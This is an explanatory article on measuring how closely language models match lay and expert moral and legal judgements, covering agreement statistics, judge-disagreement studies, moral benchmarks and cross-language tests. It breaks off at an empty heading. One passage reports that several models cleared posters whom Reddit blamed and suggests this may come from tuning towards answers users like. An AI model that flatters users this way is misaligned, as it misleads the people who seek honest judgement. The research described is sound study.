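# Can a multilingual language model match expert human judgement across cultures?

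## What would it mean for a model to match expert human judgement?

A large language model is a computer system that has learned to predict text and that people can question in ordinary words. People use it mostly for routine tasks such as writing letters, summaries and computer code, but they also ask it whether they behaved badly towards a sister, or whether an asylum claim ought to succeed. Every society already has people whose decisions on such questions carry weight, including judges, lawyers, ethicists and religious jurists. Researchers have begun to measure how often a model's decisions match theirs, and whether the result varies by language or country. This is hard to measure, mostly because "matching human judgement" can mean several things.

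### How a model arrives at a verdict

Developers train a language model on a very large body of text, cut into short pieces (words or parts of words). The model predicts each piece from the ones before it. After each batch of predictions, a training procedure adjusts the model's billions of internal numbers to make the pieces that actually came next slightly more probable. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (Caputo, 2026), an essay that compares models with judges, gives the example of "Once upon a", which a model will most likely complete with "time". The training text includes court opinions, advice columns and moral philosophy, so the model also learns how a passage that opens with the facts of a negligence claim tends to end.

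A system at this stage continues text but does not reliably answer questions, so developers tune it. In one common method, people compare pairs of answers, and further training makes the system more likely to give the kind they prefer. In another, Constitutional AI, developers write a list of principles, and a model grades answers against them.

A researcher types in the facts of a case and asks for a decision. The model computes a probability for every possible next piece of text, picks a piece, adds it to the text and repeats until the answer is complete. Many recent models write out their reasoning at length before answering. The choice of each piece usually involves some chance, so the same model may grant an application on one run and refuse it on the next. Careful researchers therefore give a model the same case many times.

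A multilingual model is trained on text in many languages, usually with far more English than any other, and uses one set of internal numbers for all of them. A pattern it learned from English text can therefore appear in a Hindi answer. "Multilingual" describes what the model can read and write, but only a test can show whether an Indian judge would consider its answer to a Hindi question sound.

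Caputo likens training and tuning a model to judging. A judge works from precedent as a model works from training text. Where several outcomes fit the precedents equally well, the judge falls back on justice, policy or principle, which play roughly the role that tuning plays for a model. The comparison is useful but loose, because precedent constrains a judge through the authority the legal system gives it, and a higher court can reverse a judge who ignores it. Training text has no such authority and affects a model mostly through how often similar text occurs, whether it comes from a supreme court or a comment thread.

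### Four things a model might match

Suppose a 78-year-old tenant loses a possession hearing. She has fourteen days to appeal, and the statute forbids courts from extending the deadline for any reason. She files on the fifteenth day because she was in hospital. The court can dismiss the appeal, hear it, or cancel the eviction immediately.

What the law requires is plain enough on these facts: dismissal. What experts decide may be something else. Imagine that seven in ten housing judges would hear the appeal, having found some way to say that the hospital stay stopped the clock. Most lay people, if a survey put the case to them, might want the eviction cancelled outright. And readers who marked a pile of anonymous written opinions might give top marks to a clear, humane, well-organised one in favour of any of the three outcomes, because they are marking the writing and the argument. A model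 could do well on one of these four measures and badly on the others. (Eric Posner and Shivam Saran's experiments on models as judges turn on just this gap between rule and sympathy.)

In ethics, a moral theory plays the role that a statute plays in law. Strict utilitarianism, which holds that the right act is the one that produces the most total welfare, gives definite answers to cases on which professional ethicists disagree. A model could apply that theory correctly and still give answers that most ethicists reject.

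The line between what experts decide and what the law requires blurs in practice, since lawyers usually write the answer key. But an answer key records what a few lawyers think the rule says when their answer affects no one, while a court record shows how judges decided real people's cases.

Good reasoning is the hardest of the four to define, and researchers have built separate tests for it. MINT Lab's *Language Model Moral Competence*, a review of this research, describes one from 2025, MoReBench, which has 1,000 scenarios and 23,018 scoring criteria that experts wrote. Its designers mark the steps of the reasoning because a moral dilemma can have several defensible conclusions, so the conclusion alone is a poor measure. Even marking only the conclusion is stricter than asking readers what they liked, because a fluent answer can please readers while leaving out the consideration that an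 expert would have put first.

### Putting a number on agreement

The simplest measure is the agreement rate, the share of cases in which two deciders reach the same decision, but it is easy to inflate.

A model can have a high agreement rate with an expert without distinguishing between cases. If a judge refuses 90 of 100 asylum applications and a model refuses all 100, their agreement rate is 90%, even though the model refuses all ten people the judge let stay. A rule that refused every application regardless of its contents would do equally well.

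Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen proposed in 1960, corrects for this. It compares the agreement that researchers observe with the agreement that chance alone would produce, given how often each decider says yes and no:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

In the example, the judge refuses in 0.9 of cases and the model refuses in all of them, so they agree in 0.9 of cases. If they refused at the same rates without reading the files, they would both refuse in 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 of cases and both grant in 0.1 × 0 = 0, so chance agreement is also 0.9. Kappa is therefore (0.9 − 0.9) / (1 − 0.9) = 0. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and a value below 0 means that the two agree less often than expected by chance.

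In a court where the judge and the model each grant half of the applications and again agree on 90 of 100, chance agreement falls to 0.5 and kappa rises to (0.9 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.8, even though the agreement rate is unchanged. A reader can therefore learn very little from the agreement rate without also knowing the share of refusals.

In its basic form, kappa gives every disagreement the same weight, although sending someone back to a country where she faces torture is a different kind of mistake from letting someone stay who had no claim. Kappa also depends on how common each outcome is, so kappas from two courts with very different grant rates aren't directly comparable.

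Many studies of moral judgement ask for ratings instead of yes-or-no answers, and they usually report a correlation, a number between −1 and 1 that measures how closely two sets of figures rise and fall together. High correlations are common in this field, but they can hide disagreement on contested cases. Suppose people rate six acts from 0 (plainly wrong) to 10 (plainly fine), and their average ratings are 0, 1, 4, 6, 9 and 10. A model gives the same acts 0, 1, 6, 4, 9 and 10. The correlation is 0.95, yet the model is on the opposite side of the midpoint from people on both contested acts, the only two on which anyone would have wanted advice. The correlation is high almost entirely because the model agrees with people on the easy cases at either end, such as theft from a beggar or the return of a lost wallet.

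Correlation does not detect a consistent bias. If a model's ratings were all half the human ratings, the two sets would have a correlation of 1, even though the model would rate no act above the midpoint of the scale.

Averaging can also hide disagreement. An average rating of 5 may come from a hundred people who all rate the act about 5, or from fifty who think it acceptable and fifty who think it extremely wrong. A model that outputs 5 matches the average in both cases, but in the second case its rating doesn't match anyone's judgement.

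### How often experts agree with one another

Whether 75% agreement between a model and a judge is good depends on how often a second judge would have agreed with the first. Agreement between experts is therefore the standard for interpreting a model's result. Without it, readers tend to assess the model as if every expert would reach the same correct answer.

Partridge and Eldridge (1974), in *The Second Circuit Sentencing Study*, measured how far real judges are from that. Earlier researchers had compared sentences that different judges gave in different cases, so they couldn't tell whether differences in sentencing came from the judges or the cases. Partridge and Eldridge, of the Federal Judicial Center, sent identical files to fifty federal trial judges in New York, Connecticut and Vermont. Each file was a presentence report, a probation office's account of the crime and the offender.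 They sent out thirty files over six weeks. Twenty came from real cases of familiar types, with names, places and dates changed, and no judge received a case he had already sentenced.

The judges disagreed a great deal. In the first case, the sentences for a union official guilty of extortionate lending and related tax offences ran from 3 years in prison to 20 years and a $65,000 fine. Twelve judges gave 15 years or more and another twelve gave 8 years and a $20,000 fine or less, so the spread was not due to just a few outliers. In a bank robbery case, the sentences ranged from 5 to 18 years. In 16 of the 20 cases, the judges did not all agree on whether the offender should go to prison at all.

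No one served these sentences, and judges may take less care over a defendant who exists only on paper. To check this, Partridge and Eldridge looked separately at eight cases of the most familiar kinds and at the 32 judges who had joined the bench before 1969, and found much the same spread. They also pointed to a bias in the other direction, because the experiment removed the variation that arises in real courts when different probation officers write the files. The study's age matters more. Federal sentencing guidelines took effect in 1987 and restricted judges' choices, so the 1974 figures describe how judges sentence when the law gives them wide discretion, not how federal courts sentence now.

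Only three of the fifty judges were consistently severe or consistently lenient, so the spread can't be explained simply by some judges being harsher than others. Partridge and Eldridge ranked each judge's sentence in thirteen of the cases, from 1 for the most severe to 50 for the least, so a judge in the middle would average 25.5. Twenty-nine judges had averages within three points of that, but 26 of them were among the ten most severe in at least one case and among the ten most lenient in at least one other. One judge with an average of 27.0 gave the lightest sentence in one case and the second heaviest in another. This matters for testing a model, because a model could match the judges' average sentence and still disagree with every judge on individual cases.

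The study's detailed tables also allow a calculation that the study does not include. In the fifth case, a man who possessed barbiturates and meant to sell them, 35 of the 42 usable sentences included prison and seven did not. Two of those judges chosen at random would agree on whether to imprison him about 72% of the time. A model that answered "prison" would agree with a randomly chosen judge 83% of the time. So a model can beat expert-to-expert agreement just by finding the majority view. Such a result would show that the model can predict the judges as a group, but it would not prove that the model judges better than they do.

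Asylum decisions, which have real consequences for applicants, are a second and starker example of expert disagreement. In *Refugee Roulette*, Ramji-Nogales, Schoenholtz and Schrag (2007) analysed about 140,000 decisions by US immigration judges from January 2000 to August 2004. No two judges decided the same file. But each court assigned cases to spread the workload, with almost no regard to their merits, so judges in the same building who heard many applicants from one country should have had broadly similar caseloads. In Miami, one judge granted 5% of Colombian applications and another granted 88%. In New York, two judges in the same suite of offices had the lowest and highest grant rates for Albanians, 5% and 96%.

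If the two Miami judges had decided the same hundred applications at their usual rates, they could have agreed on at most 17 (five grants and twelve refusals). A model's agreement with one of them would therefore not show that it was a good match for "the Miami immigration court".

A model's score would also depend on the make-up of the panel of judges it is compared with. Female immigration judges granted asylum in 53.8% of cases and male judges in 37.3%, and the gap persisted when Ramji-Nogales and colleagues held other factors constant. They warn against assuming that a judge far from the average must be wrong, since that judge may be deciding fairly while many colleagues refuse asylum too readily. A model that matches a court's average would therefore also reproduce the court's habitual errors.

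How much of this spread a legal system should tolerate is disputed. Washington University in St. Louis' *Repairing the U.S. asylum system* reports that the immigration scholar Stephen Legomsky, whom the *Stanford Law Review* asked to respond to the study, cautioned against drastic remedies.

The gap has not closed since. The Transactional Records Access Clearinghouse (TRAC), a research centre that collects and publishes US government records, follows each immigration judge's decisions. For the six years to August 2025, TRAC (2025) found the widest range in San Francisco, where one judge granted 97.1% of applications and another 4.8%. The national grant rate has changed too, falling from 38.2% in August 2024 to 19.2% in August 2025, according to TRAC's *Immigration Court Asylum Grant Rates Cut in Half While Wide Disparities* (2025). Changes in who applied may explain part of that fall. If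 a model had refused every application, its agreement with the judges would have risen from about 62% to about 81% over that year without any improvement in the model, and its kappa would have stayed at 0.

Two judges' grant rates can only put bounds on how often they would agree, because the judges decided different files. Measuring agreement directly requires several decision-makers to decide the same file, as in the 1974 experiment or in a shadow trial, where a model decides the same live cases as a human but its decisions have no effect.

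### When two experts are both right

The judges in these American studies mostly worked under the same body of law. When they disagreed, either someone had made a mistake or the law allowed more than one answer. Partridge and Eldridge thought that each judge in their study could probably have given a rational and consistent account of his own sentences, though these accounts would not all have been the same.

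Experts in different countries can also disagree without either being wrong. Suppose a widower dies without a will and leaves a son and a daughter. An English judge divides the estate equally between them, while a judge who applies classical Islamic inheritance rules gives the son two shares and the daughter one. Neither has made an error, because each has applied the law that governs the case before them. Judges can still make errors within their own system. A jurist who claimed to apply the Islamic rules but gave the daughter nothing would be wrong by those rules, and colleagues from his own tradition could point out the mistake.

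A test should therefore compare each of the model's answers with that of the judge from the country concerned. Suppose researchers instead put both judges on one panel, give a model a set of such estates, half from each country, and count how often it agrees with the panel's members. A model that answers "equal shares" wherever the family lives agrees with one of the two judges every time, so it scores 50%. A model that applies the correct law in each country also scores 50%, for the same reason. Pooling the judges therefore gives the same score to a model that ignores the difference between legal systems and one that handles it perfectly. If each answer is compared only with that of the judge from the country concerned, the second model scores 100%, while the first scores 100% on the English estates and 0% on the rest.

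Moral questions are less tidy because no statute specifies whose norms apply. Ethicists in Lagos and Oslo may disagree about how much a man owes his parents when his own children need the money. Some philosophers would say that one of them must be mistaken because there is a single moral truth. Others hold that each can be right by the standards of their own community. A study of agreement cannot settle that argument and doesn't need to. It can test whether a model's answer resembles the one that ethicists in Lagos give, and measure how far those ethicists agree among themselves. This requires recruiting ethicists in Lagos, which few researchers have done. Most cross-cultural studies compare models with lay survey respondents, and most comparisons with experts draw on a single country.

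## How closely do models match the ethical judgements of lay people and of ethicists?

Researchers who test a model's ethical judgement usually compare it with that of ordinary people, either paid survey respondents or users of an online forum. The best-known studies that involve a professional ethicist instead measure whose advice readers prefer.

### Crowds as the answer key

*Aligning AI With Shared Human Values* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) introduced ETHICS, a collection of more than 130,000 examples for testing whether a model can predict common moral judgements. Four of its five parts take their names from moral philosophy: justice, virtue ethics, utilitarianism and deontology (the ethics of duties and rules). The fifth covers everyday moral common sense. English speakers from the United States, Canada and Britain, rather than philosophers, supplied the answers, mostly through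 Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks. Some workers wrote scenarios, others labelled them again, and the researchers discarded those on which people disagreed. The researchers also took longer scenarios from a Reddit forum where people describe what they did and users vote on whether they were in the wrong. They kept only posts with at least 100 votes and 95% agreement.

A "correct" answer in ETHICS is the one that nearly all lay people in three rich English-speaking countries would give to an easy case. The models of 2020 still made many mistakes. The best of them, ALBERT-xxlarge, averaged 71.0% after training on ETHICS examples, and 47.9% on a harder set from which the researchers had filtered out superficial clues. Random guessing would score 24.2%. Indian annotators matched the answer key 93.9% of the time on the common-sense test. Hendrycks and colleagues interpreted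 the mismatches as a sign of some cultural disagreement, although ordinary mistakes probably account for some of them.

A year later, Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2021), in *Can Machines Learn Morality?*, introduced Delphi, a model built specifically to give moral verdicts. They trained it on 1.7 million judgements of everyday situations, again from crowds. Delphi rated "helping a friend" as good and "helping a friend spread fake news" as bad. On unseen examples, it predicted the crowd's judgement 92.8% of the time, against 60.2% for GPT-3, a general-purpose model of the period. But these examples came from the same collection as the training examples, so Delphi, unlike GPT-3, had learned how these particular annotators answered.

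Jiang and colleagues called Delphi descriptive, meaning that it predicts what people think rather than prescribing what is right. *A Word on Machine Ethics* (2021), a response to their work, rejects this distinction, arguing that a system that gives moral judgements inevitably creates and reinforces norms. LaCroix and Luccioni (2022), in *Metaethical Perspectives on 'Benchmarking' AI Ethics*, go further and argue that it is impossible to build a benchmark for how ethical a system is. They would prefer researchers to talk about values, because researchers would then have to say whose values they mean. Researchers can still measure how often Delphi agrees with Mechanical Turk workers, but these objections show why it is wrong to call the 92.8% agreement rate "accuracy".

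### A correlation of 0.95

*Can AI language models replace human participants?* (Dillion, Tandon and colleagues, 2023) convinced many people that general-purpose models had caught up. The researchers took 464 moral scenarios from five published psychology papers. Each scenario had an average human rating on a scale from very immoral to very moral. They showed GPT-3.5 sixteen other scenarios before asking it to rate the 464. Its ratings had a correlation of 0.95 with the human averages. In the one dataset that allowed comparison by gender and age, the correlation stayed above 0.93 for men, for women and for different age groups. GPT-3.5 also beat Delphi on these scenarios without any special moral training set.

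The scenarios in this collection run from yelling at a server to saving someone from an oncoming car, and such a wide range makes a high correlation more likely. The disagreements that Dillion and colleagues highlighted involved competing intuitions. People condemned coaches who rooted for the opposing team, while GPT-3.5 did not, and the model judged killing enemies in war more harshly than people did. Dillion and colleagues called the correlation "just one anecdote" and made no strong claim based on it.

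Critics mainly questioned whether GPT-3.5 had responded to the moral content at all. The scenarios came from published papers, and similar sentences are common on the internet. Dillion and colleagues had checked that the model was not just reproducing memorised items, but a model can also do well by recognising a familiar kind of sentence. To test this, Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, changed a few letters or words in each of 30 scenarios so that the meaning changed a great deal. They collected new ratings, from −4 to 4, from people and from several models.

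GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, sometimes missed small changes in wording that altered people's moral judgements. People gave cutting off a local elder's beard "to shame him" an average rating of −2.94, and the model rated it −3.90. When "shame" was changed to "shave", the human average rose to 0.48, but the model's rating rose only to −3.82. People rated closing a lift door on an elderly neighbour −2.36, and the model rated it −3.47. When the neighbour was changed to an elderly mosquito, the ratings were 1.22 and −3.28. The model also missed a change that made an action worse. People approved of someone who always paid off debts before making a purchase, but not when the purchase was food for their children. GPT-4o-mini approved slightly more after that change.

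Some of the altered sentences are silly, and a reader who expects a moral question might take "shave" for a misprint. Some people may have done so, since they disagreed much more about the altered items than about the originals. The model also did respond to some changes. When "broke the hand of a wounded combatant" became "took the hand", its rating moved by 1.35 points and the human average by 1.14. GPT-4o-mini is weak by present standards, and a better model may well notice changes that it missed. Still, Schröder and colleagues found notable discrepancies even in Centaur, a model that other researchers had trained further on about ten million human responses from psychology experiments. A correlation of 0.95 on familiar items is therefore poor evidence of how a model will judge the unfamiliar cases that people often bring when they seek moral advice.

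In the same ratings, the model's answers also vary much less than people's. On the original beard item, human ratings had a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 1.8, compared with 0.04 for GPT-4o-mini. *Diminished diversity-of-thought in a standard large language model* (Park, Schoenegger and Zhu, 2024) had reported the same pattern in GPT-3.5, which answered questions of moral philosophy the same way on nearly every run, as if they had a correct answer. Dillion and colleagues had acknowledged this limitation in 2023, writing that a model can act as only a single participant.

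### What Reddit thinks

Li, Kang and De Bie (2025), in *Human-AI Moral Judgment Congruence on Real-World Scenarios*, tested models on real quarrels, which are longer and messier than one-sentence scenarios. They collected 847 top-rated posts, averaging about 430 words, from r/AmItheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people describe a personal conflict and ask whether they behaved badly. The forum had blamed the poster in 454 of them and cleared the poster in 393. They told five models, all current in 2025, to act as impartial evaluators and give a verdict on each post.

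| Model | Agreement when Reddit blamed the poster | Agreement when Reddit cleared the poster | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.0 Sonnet | 68.5% | 87.0% | 77% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 69.2% | 86.3% | 77% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 73.8% | 74.8% | 74% |
| Qwen 3 | 55.9% | 84.7% | 69% |
| OpenAI o4-mini | 50.9% | 89.3% | 69% |

The last column combines the other two, weighted by the number of posts of each kind. A rule that blamed every poster would have scored 54%.

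Four of the five models were clearly more lenient than Reddit. OpenAI's o4-mini cleared nearly half of the people the forum had blamed. The exception was Gemini 2.5 Flash, whose errors were split almost evenly between leniency and harshness. When Li and colleagues took a majority vote of the models, it cleared 155 of 431 blamed posters (36%) and blamed 38 of 382 cleared ones (10%). Those counts imply 76% agreement with Reddit and a Cohen's kappa of about 0.53.

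This agreement is only moderate, though the cases ought to be easy. Li and colleagues had removed contested posts, so two regular voters on the forum would presumably agree on most of the rest. The posts also go back to 2018, and some probably appeared with their verdicts in the models' training text, which would raise agreement.

It is not clear why the models were lenient. Li and colleagues suspected, based on a preliminary count of keywords, that the models gave too much weight to practical justifications. The models may also have been lenient because developers tune them on answers that users like, and few users like to hear that they behaved badly, but Li and colleagues did not test this. Some of the models were even more lenient when the posts were in Chinese.

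Earlier models leaned in different directions. According to MINT Lab, Sachdeva and van Nuenen tested seven models on more than 10,000 dilemmas from the same forum and found that Llama 2 blamed the poster in 79.2% of cases, while Claude Haiku cleared the poster in 86.9%. Together, the seven models came close to the human consensus, perhaps because opposite errors cancelled out. The five newer models mostly erred in the same direction, so a vote among them could not correct the error.

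The human judgements in this comparison also deserve some suspicion. Reddit's voters are volunteers who enjoy judging strangers, and they hear only one side of the story. Li and colleagues acknowledge that these voters mostly hold Western views. Where a model's verdicts are more lenient than the voters', an ethicist might agree with the model, but these data can't show whether that is so because no ethicist read the posts.

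### When the people being matched disagree

ETHICS and the Reddit study both discard the cases on which people split, but Hendrycks and colleagues kept about 1,000 contested posts to test separately whether models could identify contested cases. They measured how often a model was less certain about a contested case than about a clear one, where 50% is chance. RoBERTa-large scored 69%, BERT-large 58%, and ALBERT-xxlarge, the best model on the main test, 56%. Later models did better on a similar task. MINT Lab reports that when Scherrer and colleagues gave models 1,367 scenarios in 2023, most models expressed uncertainty about the ambiguous ones and chose the common-sense action in the rest.

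Another way to handle disagreement is to keep all the labels and estimate how much to trust each one. Suppose three annotators judge whether a social media post appeals to fairness. The first two, who are each right 60% of the time, say yes, and the third, who is right 90% of the time, says no. A majority vote would record "yes" and mark a model's "no" as wrong.

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on evidence, gives a different result. If the true answer is yes, the probability of getting these three labels is 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.036. If it is no, the probability is 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.144. Assuming that the two answers were equally likely beforehand, the probability of "yes" is

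0.036 / (0.036 + 0.144) = 0.2

so the model that said "no" was probably right. In practice nobody knows in advance how reliable each annotator is, but with enough overlapping labels a statistical model can estimate the annotators' reliability and the answers together. It can then place a language model among the human annotators as one more annotator with its own error rates, where a fixed answer key would treat every departure from the majority as the language model's mistake.

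Maciej Skorski and Alina Landowska's Bayesian evaluation of language models accounts for disagreement among annotators. It tests whether a model recognises moral content in a text, which is a different skill from reaching a moral verdict. If a speech appeals to loyalty to defend a massacre, a model can correctly label it "loyalty" without judging whether the massacre was wrong.

The method would also need care if applied to moral verdicts, because it treats an unusual label as a likely error. That is reasonable when annotators are deciding whether a post mentions fairness. But annotators who consistently disagree with the majority about euthanasia may simply hold a different moral view, and marking them down as unreliable would favour the majority's view.

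### Readers' ratings of moral advice

In a separate line of research, people rate what models write about moral questions. This work goes back to the Moral Turing Test, which a machine passes if people cannot tell what it says about morality from what a human says. In a variant, the comparative test, the machine passes if people rate its answers at least as highly as a human's.

*Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test* (Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues, 2024) compared GPT-4's moral explanations with those of 68 undergraduates in an introductory philosophy course. The students explained why ten acts, ranging from robbery at gunpoint to wearing a T-shirt to a funeral, were or were not wrong. Raters picked the best student answer for each act, and the researchers paired it with GPT-4's first attempt. A sample of 286 American adults, who did not yet know that a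 computer was involved, then compared the two on ten qualities. They preferred GPT-4's passages on seven, including intelligence, trustworthiness and fairness, and showed no clear preference on compassion, emotion or bias.

The preference was consistent but not huge. When asked which passage they agreed with more, the typical participant chose GPT-4's two more times out of ten than the student's. Once they learned that one passage in each pair came from a computer, 80% of participants identified it correctly more than half the time, so GPT-4 passed the comparative test but failed the original one. Many said word choice and length gave GPT-4 away. A peer-reviewed reply, *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs*, attributes the higher ratings to style as well.

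A 2025 study by Dillion and three colleagues compared GPT-4o with an expert, Kwame Anthony Appiah, a philosopher at New York University who answers readers' dilemmas in "The Ethicist", a column in the *New York Times*. In the study, 900 people rated advice from Appiah and from GPT-4o on 50 dilemmas from the column, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-4o outperforms human experts in moral reasoning, study finds*. They rated GPT-4o's advice as more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct, but their ratings for nuance did not differ significantly. GPT-4o used more moral and more positive language than Appiah did, which explained only part of its advantage.

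These raters were lay people. Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2026), in *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice*, also had experts rate the columnist's advice and the model's. They collected the ratings in autumn 2023, so the model is the original GPT-4. They used twenty dilemmas from the same column, all published after GPT-4's release, and gave the model one of Appiah's replies as a guide to style. The raters were 17 academics and clergy, 69 business students and 100 people recruited online, and none of them knew who had written which advice.

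Some participants rated single pieces of advice for usefulness on a seven-point scale, and GPT-4 and the columnist scored about the same. Others saw advice from both and chose GPT-4's 57% of the time. Experts chose it 55.5% of the time, but only eleven experts made this comparison. Given the statistical uncertainty that Meincke and colleagues report, the true rate among experts could be anywhere from about a third to three quarters, which is too wide a range to say whether they prefer the model or the columnist.

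None of these ratings shows that a model and an ethicist reach the same decision. Suppose a woman asks whether she should tell her brother that his fiancée once went to prison. The columnist says no, because the story is the fiancée's to tell. The model says yes, because he is about to marry her without knowing. A reader might find both replies thoughtful and rate each six out of seven, even though they give opposite advice. By contrast, in one of Aharoni and colleagues' pairs, the student and GPT-4 both called the armed robbery wrong, so any preference between their answers had to come from the explanations.

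A 57% preference for the model's advice is compatible with any agreement rate between 0% and 100%. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist interviewed in Scientific American's *AI Chatbots Seem as Ethical as a New York Times Advice Columnist*, objected to using the crowd as a judge at all. A rater who skims the letter and both answers may resist a conclusion that Appiah reached after long thought, and the average of many hasty ratings is not necessarily more reliable than his judgement. Christian Terwiesch, one of the researchers on the expert-panel study, told Scientific American that persuasive skill can itself convince people that advice is good. A researcher named Maier makes the same point in PsyPost's *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice*. Maier adds that models lean towards inaction more than people do and can favour yes or no regardless of the case.

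Expert ratings are still useful. When a dilemma has several defensible answers, an ethicist may disagree with a piece of advice and still consider it competent, and a panel's blind ratings can record that judgement. For someone who only wants a sensible second opinion, these ratings may be more useful than a measure of agreement. But a hospital can't learn from them whether a model would have made the same recommendation as its ethics committee.

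### Comparisons with ethicists' own decisions

Medicine is a natural place to look for that kind of evidence because clinical ethicists give recommendations on actual cases, such as a patient who refuses treatment. *Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment* describes an early system, MedEthEx, that was designed to learn directly from a professional medical ethicist. For each possible response to a series of scenarios, the ethicist scored how strongly four duties applied: respect for the patient's autonomy, avoiding harm, doing good, and justice. She also said which response was right overall. The program then searched for a rule that would explain all her choices in terms of those scores and used it to predict her advice in new cases.

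MedEthEx needed one definite answer per training case, so it could not learn from two ethicists who disagreed and could at best imitate one person well. Medical ethicists disagree about particular cases and general principles, so a system that matched one of them perfectly might match another only moderately well. The columnist studies have the same weakness, since Appiah is the only ethicist whose advice they compare with the model's.

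Newer work on language models in medicine does not always involve ethicists. *Evaluating ChatGPT's moral competence in health care-related ethical problems*, from 2024, reports 100 runs of a moral competence test that includes a doctor's dilemma, half with GPT-3.5 and half with GPT-4. It finds that the two versions rated many of the arguments significantly differently, but it does not show which version a clinical ethicist would agree with.

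A hospital would want to know how often a current model makes the same recommendation as several clinical ethicists who decided the same cases independently, compared with how often those ethicists agreed with one another. None of the studies described here provides that comparison. Even a small study, with ten ethicists and fifty old cases, would provide more information about agreement than another thousand ratings of newspaper advice.

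Experts wrote the marking criteria for some tests of reasoning, including MoReBench. MINT Lab reports that models satisfied 77.5% of MoReBench's criteria about avoiding harm but only 41.5% of those about logical reasoning. An answer can therefore seem responsible to a reader while skipping steps that an expert would expect.

MINT Lab also describes two experiments by Kilov and colleagues (2025) that are relevant to the newspaper studies. In the first, which used standard ethical vignettes, models generally outperformed non-expert humans, and GPT-4o scored higher on four of five aspects of moral competence. The second used new scenarios that mixed the morally relevant facts with irrelevant ones and left out morally loaded language. Several models did significantly worse than people on these, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet became much worse at identifying which facts mattered. A letter to an ethics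 column is closer to the first experiment, because the writer has already noticed the moral problem and explained it, whereas a clinical ethicist often starts from a patient's notes, in which nobody has yet identified the problem.

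## Does a model's moral verdict change with the language of the question?

Nearly all the tests described so far present cases in English. Someone who describes a family quarrel to a model in Hindi can't tell whether the model would have given the same verdict in English. To find out, researchers measure cross-language consistency, which is how often a model gives the same verdict on the same case in different languages.

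### Changing only the language

Researchers translate a set of cases into every language in the test. They check that the translations keep the meaning, ideally by having native speakers read them. Then they give every version to the same model, with the instructions in the language of the case, and count how often the verdict changes. This count measures consistency but not correctness, because a model could give the same verdict in all six languages and disagree with the speakers of five of them. So they also need judgements from speakers of each language.

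A translation error can look like a moral difference. Suppose the English case is "I put my father in a home without asking him", and the translator uses the ordinary word for a house. If the model condemns the act in English but approves of it in the other language, a researcher who reads only the verdicts might conclude that duties to parents are weaker in the second language. Sometimes no exact translation exists. A Hindi translator has to decide whether an "uncle" is the father's brother or the mother's, and a family may have different duties to each. Mistakes in translating the instructions are worse. If a model should answer 1 for "wrong" and 0 for "not wrong", and the translation makes it unclear which number means which, every verdict in that language becomes unreliable.

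### Three sources of human judgement

*One Model, Many Morals* (Farid, Lin and colleagues, 2025; heavily revised in 2026) reports a test of this kind. The revised version covers 13 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, from Meta's Llama 3 family (2024) to Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4 (both 2026). It tests them in Arabic, Chinese, English, Hindi, Russian and Spanish.

The human judgements come from four datasets. ETHICS and MoralExceptQA are originally English, and MoralExceptQA consists of 148 cases in which someone might be justified in breaking a rule. CMoralEval was written and labelled in Chinese by Chinese researchers. Farid and colleagues translated these three with SeamlessM4T, a translation model that native speakers had judged better than several alternatives on a sample. The fourth, UniMoral, needs no translation because its compilers collected dilemmas and judgements separately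 in each language. Farid and colleagues used 194 of its dilemmas per language.

They scored the models with weighted F1, a number from 0 to 1 that rises as a model's answers match the human ones and that takes account of errors on each possible answer. Tossing a coin on an evenly split yes-or-no question would score about 0.5. Averaging the 13 models' scores in the study's detailed tables gives these figures:

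| Language of the question | English-origin judgements (MoralExceptQA) | Chinese-origin judgements (CMoralEval) | Native judgements (UniMoral) |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.72 | 0.52 | 0.75 |
| Spanish | 0.61 | 0.47 | 0.63 |
| Russian | 0.59 | 0.51 | 0.57 |
| Chinese | 0.56 | 0.46 | 0.62 |
| Arabic | 0.37 | 0.33 | 0.47 |
| Hindi | 0.32 | 0.37 | 0.32 |

Farid and colleagues conclude that models generally do best in English, whichever source supplies the judgements. This is surprising for the Chinese cases (middle column), where one would expect Chinese to do best, but the evidence there is thin. Every average is close to or below the level of a coin toss, and English and Russian are nearly equal. English averages higher than Chinese mainly because three of the four Gemma 4 models did far better in English, while seven of the 13 models scored higher in Chinese. Still, asking in Chinese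 gave the models no clear advantage on Chinese cases, which is a bad sign for anyone who hopes that a model picks up local norms along with the language.

The native judgements are better evidence for an English advantage, since poor translation can't explain it. But if the Hindi dilemmas differ from the English ones, they may also be harder. Some scores are also too low to reflect moral disagreement. For example, Gemma 4's 26-billion-parameter model scored 0.13 in both Arabic and Hindi. A model could score that badly by always picking the same option or misreading which number stands for which option.

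A model can avoid a large gap between languages. Llama 3.3 70B, a model from 2024, scored between 0.67 and 0.76 on the native dilemmas in all six languages, with its highest score in Arabic. Qwen3.5-27B had the highest average in the study and scored 0.90 on native dilemmas in both English and Arabic, but only 0.34 in Hindi.

To check whether translation had caused the differences, Farid and colleagues turned scenarios into embeddings, lists of numbers that place texts with similar meanings close together. Translations of the same scenario clustered tightly. This rules out gross errors, but embeddings mostly capture a sentence's topic, so a single wrong word could reverse the moral meaning while barely changing the embedding. The "shame" and "shave" versions of the beard sentence, for example, would probably have similar embeddings.

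In one of the study's examples, someone who usually exercises with a trainer has stopped because the trainer has overworked herself and is taking a break. The model judged this explanation reasonable in Chinese, English, Russian and Spanish, although the Russian answer gave the odd reason that the break might show the trainer was inefficient. In Arabic, the model judged the explanation unreasonable on the ground that the trainer could no longer train effectively. This looks more like a misreading than a reflection of Arab culture.

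### Similar reasoning, different verdicts

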